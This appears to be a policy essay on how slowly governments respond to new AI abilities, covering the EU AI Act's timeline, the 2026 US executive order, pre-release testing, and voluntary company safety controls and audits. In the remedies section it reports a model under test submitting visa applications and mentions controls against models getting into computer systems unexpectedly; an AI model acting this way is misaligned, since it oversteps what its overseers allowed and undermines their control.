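Governments respond to a new AI ability only after several delays, and outdated beliefs cause only some of them. Somebody has to measure the ability, officials have to hear of the result, they have to agree on a rule, and the rule has to take effect:

total delay = time to measurement + time to official awareness + time to decision + time to enforcement

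The first two terms make up the officials' awareness lag, and the other two come from procedure and politics. A month's delay has the same effect in any of the four terms, and at METR's latest rate the best models' time horizon grows by about a fifth in that month. Besides adding delay, outdated beliefs may lead officials to write the wrong rule.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants. Chatbot providers only had to tell users that they were talking to a machine. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the proposal had no category for one, although OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3 almost a year earlier.

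National governments and the European Parliament then amended the proposal. The governments' draft of November 2021 was the first to mention general-purpose AI, a year before ChatGPT came out. In the table, that draft counts as the first sign of official awareness.

| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to measurement | GPT-3's completion to OpenAI's paper of May 2020 | unknown |
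| Measurement to official awareness | May 2020 to November 2021 | 18 months |
| Awareness to decision | November 2021 to final adoption in May 2024 | 30 months |
| Decision to enforcement | May 2024 to August 2026 | 26 months |
| Total since measurement | | 74 months |

Outdated beliefs directly explain at most 18 months of the 74-month delay, or about a quarter. That may be an overestimate, because some officials probably knew about GPT-3 and thought it too weak or too little used to regulate. But surprise also lengthened the next stage, because Parliament had to write new rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT while already working on the act. If that added half a year, outdated beliefs account for about a third of the delay.

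Most of the remaining delay came from procedure and politics. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models, and the talks nearly failed. GPT-4's abilities were widely known by then, but the three governments worried about holding back European developers. The final act gave companies until August 2025 to comply, and the Commission had to wait another year to enforce the duties.

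The high-risk duties have taken even longer. They were due in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Outdated beliefs about AI had little to do with the delay, which happened because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late and businesses wanted simpler rules.

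The governments adopted the act eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4o, which had a time horizon of about nine minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out half a year before enforcement began, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

### A faster case

The US government acted much faster in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking ability in April, and by 16 April members of a House subcommittee were anxiously discussing it with experts (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). The administration had consistently resisted rules that might slow AI down, and Mondaq (2026) attributes its change of course to the new frontier models. President Trump called off the planned 21 May signing of an executive order because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, PBS reported. On 2 June he signed a revised version, the White House's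 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order called for a framework for testing models before release, which officials finished by the 1 August deadline, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

The process took about four months from Anthropic's announcement. Outdated beliefs seem to have added hardly any of that time, and the president's objection added 12 days. The comparison with the EU is unfair in one respect, because the American framework is voluntary, covers only hacking and needed no vote in Congress. Still, the comparison suggests a government can respond within months when a company tells it plainly what a model can do.

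### The evidence dilemma

Officials who know what AI can do may still not know what harm will follow, because AI improves from month to month while evidence about its risks comes slowly. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the *evidence dilemma* in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations helped shape the report, which summarises research for governments without recommending policies.

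David Collingridge described an older form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car that thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong.

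Officials dealing with AI can look up some of the evidence they lack, whereas the royal commission could not have looked up the road deaths of later decades. For example, o3's published result on the virology test soon overtook the experts' forecast. An official who relied on the forecast alone would have thought she had at least five years to collect evidence about what such a model might do. Companies hold other evidence privately because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, their internal systems are more capable than their public ones.

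An official who assumes that unread or withheld results don't exist will think the dilemma is worse than it is. But nobody can answer some questions yet. No published trial shows whether the models of late 2026 help novices to make a virus, and the trial with 2025 models showed that test scores are a poor predictor of this. Better knowledge of capabilities would therefore reduce the dilemma but not remove it.

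### Why the Safety Report added updates

Even the expert-written Safety Report has had trouble keeping up. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 and recorded that some experts thought severe risks were decades away, while others expected them within a few years. A shorter "Key Update" followed in October because the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). A second update, on risk management and technical safeguards, came out in November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

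In their opinion piece *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, lead writers Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that the best time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. They added that people soon take new abilities for granted, which makes it hard to judge how fast AI is improving.

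The second annual edition, published in February 2026, used evidence from before December 2025. It described AI agents as reliably completing some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, completed tasks of a little over an hour at METR's 80% standard. If "reliably" refers to that standard, the figure was too low by a factor of two when published.

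### How officials learn what AI can do

| Source | Speed | Independence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Company briefings | before or at release | low |
| Officials' own use | soon after release | high, but covers few tasks |
| Fellows and advisers | depends on the person | varies |
| Technology assessment offices | usually months | high |
| Government testing | before release | high, but companies control access |

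AI companies are the first to know what their models can do, and they spend heavily on telling Congress what they want it to hear. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in a year, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though not all of Google's and Meta's spending concerned AI. Company briefings substitute for in-house experts where legislators have none. The information may be accurate but selective, because a company can gain from advertising what a model can do while playing down the risks.

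Congress has some independent help. Fellowship programmes such as Horizon and TechCongress place technical experts in its offices, though critics say some of these programmes are too close to the industry. Samuel Hammond, whose think tank trains congressional staff, told Transformer that people come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. A fellow can respond to such a request the same day, but one who left an AI company a year ago no longer knows what its internal models can do.

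Congress used to get advice on new technology from its Office of Technology Assessment. Founded in 1972, the office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, some of them quick reactions and others long studies, under a politically balanced board, until Congress abolished it. A team of more than 100 people at the Government Accountability Office now does part of that work. Germany kept its equivalent, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release. That was quick for a parliament, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 by then.

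Officials also use AI themselves. In the Penta Group survey of federal policymakers and senior staff that Hawkins reported, six in ten used it at least once a day, most often for background research, writing and brainstorming. This gives them experience that doesn't depend on what companies tell them, but asking short research questions teaches them little about what a model can do on longer technical tasks. Officials who use a free or outdated product at work also don't see what the most capable models can do.

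Government testing does best on both counts. Britain's AISI can exceed normal civil service pay limits to attract experts, and it measured how much models' hacking ability grows with a larger token budget. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The National Security Agency wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

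Lawmakers don't automatically learn what testers find, and they can't update their beliefs from classified results they never see. In September the White House still hadn't published its testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Whether to act before the harm

One side wants governments to act on what they expect AI to be able to do. Its best argument is the sum of delays, since a law that takes two years to come into force will apply to models that don't exist yet. Lawmakers can estimate what those models will be able to do from the current time horizon and its growth. In May 2024, starting from GPT-4o's nine minutes and a doubling time of 196 days (METR's figure for the period since 2019), they would have expected this for August 2026, 803 days later:

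9 minutes × 2^(803/196) ≈ 2.6 hours

That is almost five times lower than what Opus 4.6 had already reached, but assuming no change would have given a figure 80 times too low. Lawmakers could do this calculation now, but they couldn't have done it at the time because METR published its trend only in 2025.

Some campaigners want Congress to require testing before release. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes two who called for this as soon as Trump signed his order. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that even OpenAI asked for quick legislation, and that one of its executives urged "meaningful action over policy perfection".

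Some people would rather wait for demonstrated harm before regulating AI. Forecasts of harm are often wrong, existing laws already cover crimes such as fraud and hacking, and a country that restrains its own companies may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of any. Preventing "overregulation" is one aim of the White House's new AI task force, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). However, waiting adds another delay, because the harm has to happen and somebody has to trace it to AI. That delay may be acceptable for harms that start small and that people can undo, but waiting is a poor policy when the risk is a single large catastrophe or the release of dangerous model weights that nobody can recall.

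A third proposal, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also favour, is to build *resilience*, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Bengio and colleagues list stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions able to deal with new threats. Much of this is useful regardless of what AI can do next year.

Preparing for one threat can also protect an organisation from another, as happened with encryption. In 2024 the US standards agency published methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some older cryptography, but that the new methods were unaffected. Organisations that had already switched were therefore protected. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the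 White House judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But Anthropic and OpenAI both brought forward their own switch, so resilience also depends on having some idea of when a capability will arrive.

### Rules written in alarm

Rules written in alarm at new AI systems can become as outdated as rules written in ignorance of them. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, European lawmakers decided to impose extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. In September 2024, less than four months after they adopted the AI Act, OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Bengio and colleagues explain that such models undermine this kind of threshold because developers can now improve results by using more computation when the model answers, which the threshold doesn't count. Lawmakers had foreseen some trouble and let the European Commission change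 the number.

Something similar could happen in the United States. According to LaCasse's sources, the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill. Lawmakers in a hurry tend to write rules aimed at the most recent incident, though a bill can be sound whatever prompted it.

This objection is good against hasty rules but weak against better information, because surprise causes alarm and officials who have followed AI closely are surprised less often. An awareness lag can therefore cause years of inaction and then a rushed law. Lawmakers can also limit the damage by giving a rule an expiry date or a compulsory review, which follows Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible.

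### Remedies

Testing models before release can make the awareness lag negative, because officials learn what a model can do before the public gets it. How much they learn depends on how long they have the model. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump's rejected May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order gives up to 30 before the model goes to other trusted partners. METR's time-horizon tests take at least one to two weeks, so 14 days would leave little time to repeat a suspicious result or try a larger token budget. Thirty days is probably enough for a hacking test but far too short for a trial with human participants, like Active Site's, which ran for eight weeks before the results could be analysed.

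A testing regime that starts at release also misses models that companies use only internally. Disclosing internal models would fill that gap, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far, despite the redactions. Incident reports can help too, but they reveal only the abilities that happen to cause trouble. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force took its first action after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told companies to report such incidents.

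Standing forecasts take few resources to produce, and the 2026 Safety Report already includes some from the Forecasting Research Institute. But their record is poor: the institute's panel forecast METR's time horizon less accurately than a simple continuation of the trend would have. An official who receives such a forecast should also see the latest measurement and a continuation of the trend.

The most ambitious remedy is a rule triggered by measured capability. With an ordinary law, a government goes through all four delays whenever AI gains a new kind of ability. With a trigger, it makes the decision and prepares the enforcement in advance, so that afterwards

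delay for each new model = time to test it + time for officials to confirm the result

Trump's order has a trigger of this kind. The NSA maintains a classified test of hacking ability, and its director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Unlike the EU's threshold, this one would cover a model that became more dangerous without more training. But it depends on tests that tend to understate what models can do, and officials will have to replace the test when models score close to full marks. Passing the threshold has very little effect anyway, because developers take part voluntarily and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

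Keeping the test secret makes it harder for companies to train models for it, but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes that independent federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. That would take more time and money, but spending a few days checking the test seems better than acting quickly on a wrong result.

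### The deadlines of December and January

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will add their own controls. In September 2026 they signed an accord that contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
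|---|---|
| Engage an outside auditor | end of December 2026 |
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | end of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | end of December 2026 |
| Put minimum standards for those controls in place | end of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members review compliance | end of January 2027 |

Four months from signature to minimum standards is very fast compared with the EU AI Act, but at METR's latest rate the best models' time horizon more than doubles in that time. The companies can move this quickly because the pledges are voluntary and they write the standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before anyone outside it learned anything new. The controls also mainly address behaviour, such as keeping models from getting into computer systems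 unexpectedly, but an auditor with access to unreleased models could still learn a great deal about what they can do. Telling officials would shorten the awareness lag.

California's new laws are slower and more binding. LaCasse reported in September 2026 that one provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, with a deadline of 1 January 2028, and the other requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. If METR's latest rate continued, the best models' time horizon would grow about 20-fold between that report and the 2028 deadline.

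There is little evidence that any of these remedies leads to better or earlier rules. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, partly because companies report so few incidents. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on those findings written before the EU's enforcement powers began, BISI considered it uncertain whether the act could close the gap between capabilities and safeguards. There is somewhat better evidence that disclosure changes beliefs. Davidson revised his view within days of METR's assessment, and members of Congress were discussing Mythos Preview in the month Anthropic announced it. Nobody seems to have measured how far behind officials are before and after they get a testing institute, a fellow or a standing forecast. A government could find out cheaply by asking a random half of its officials, before a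 briefing, what the best current model can do, and asking the other half afterwards.
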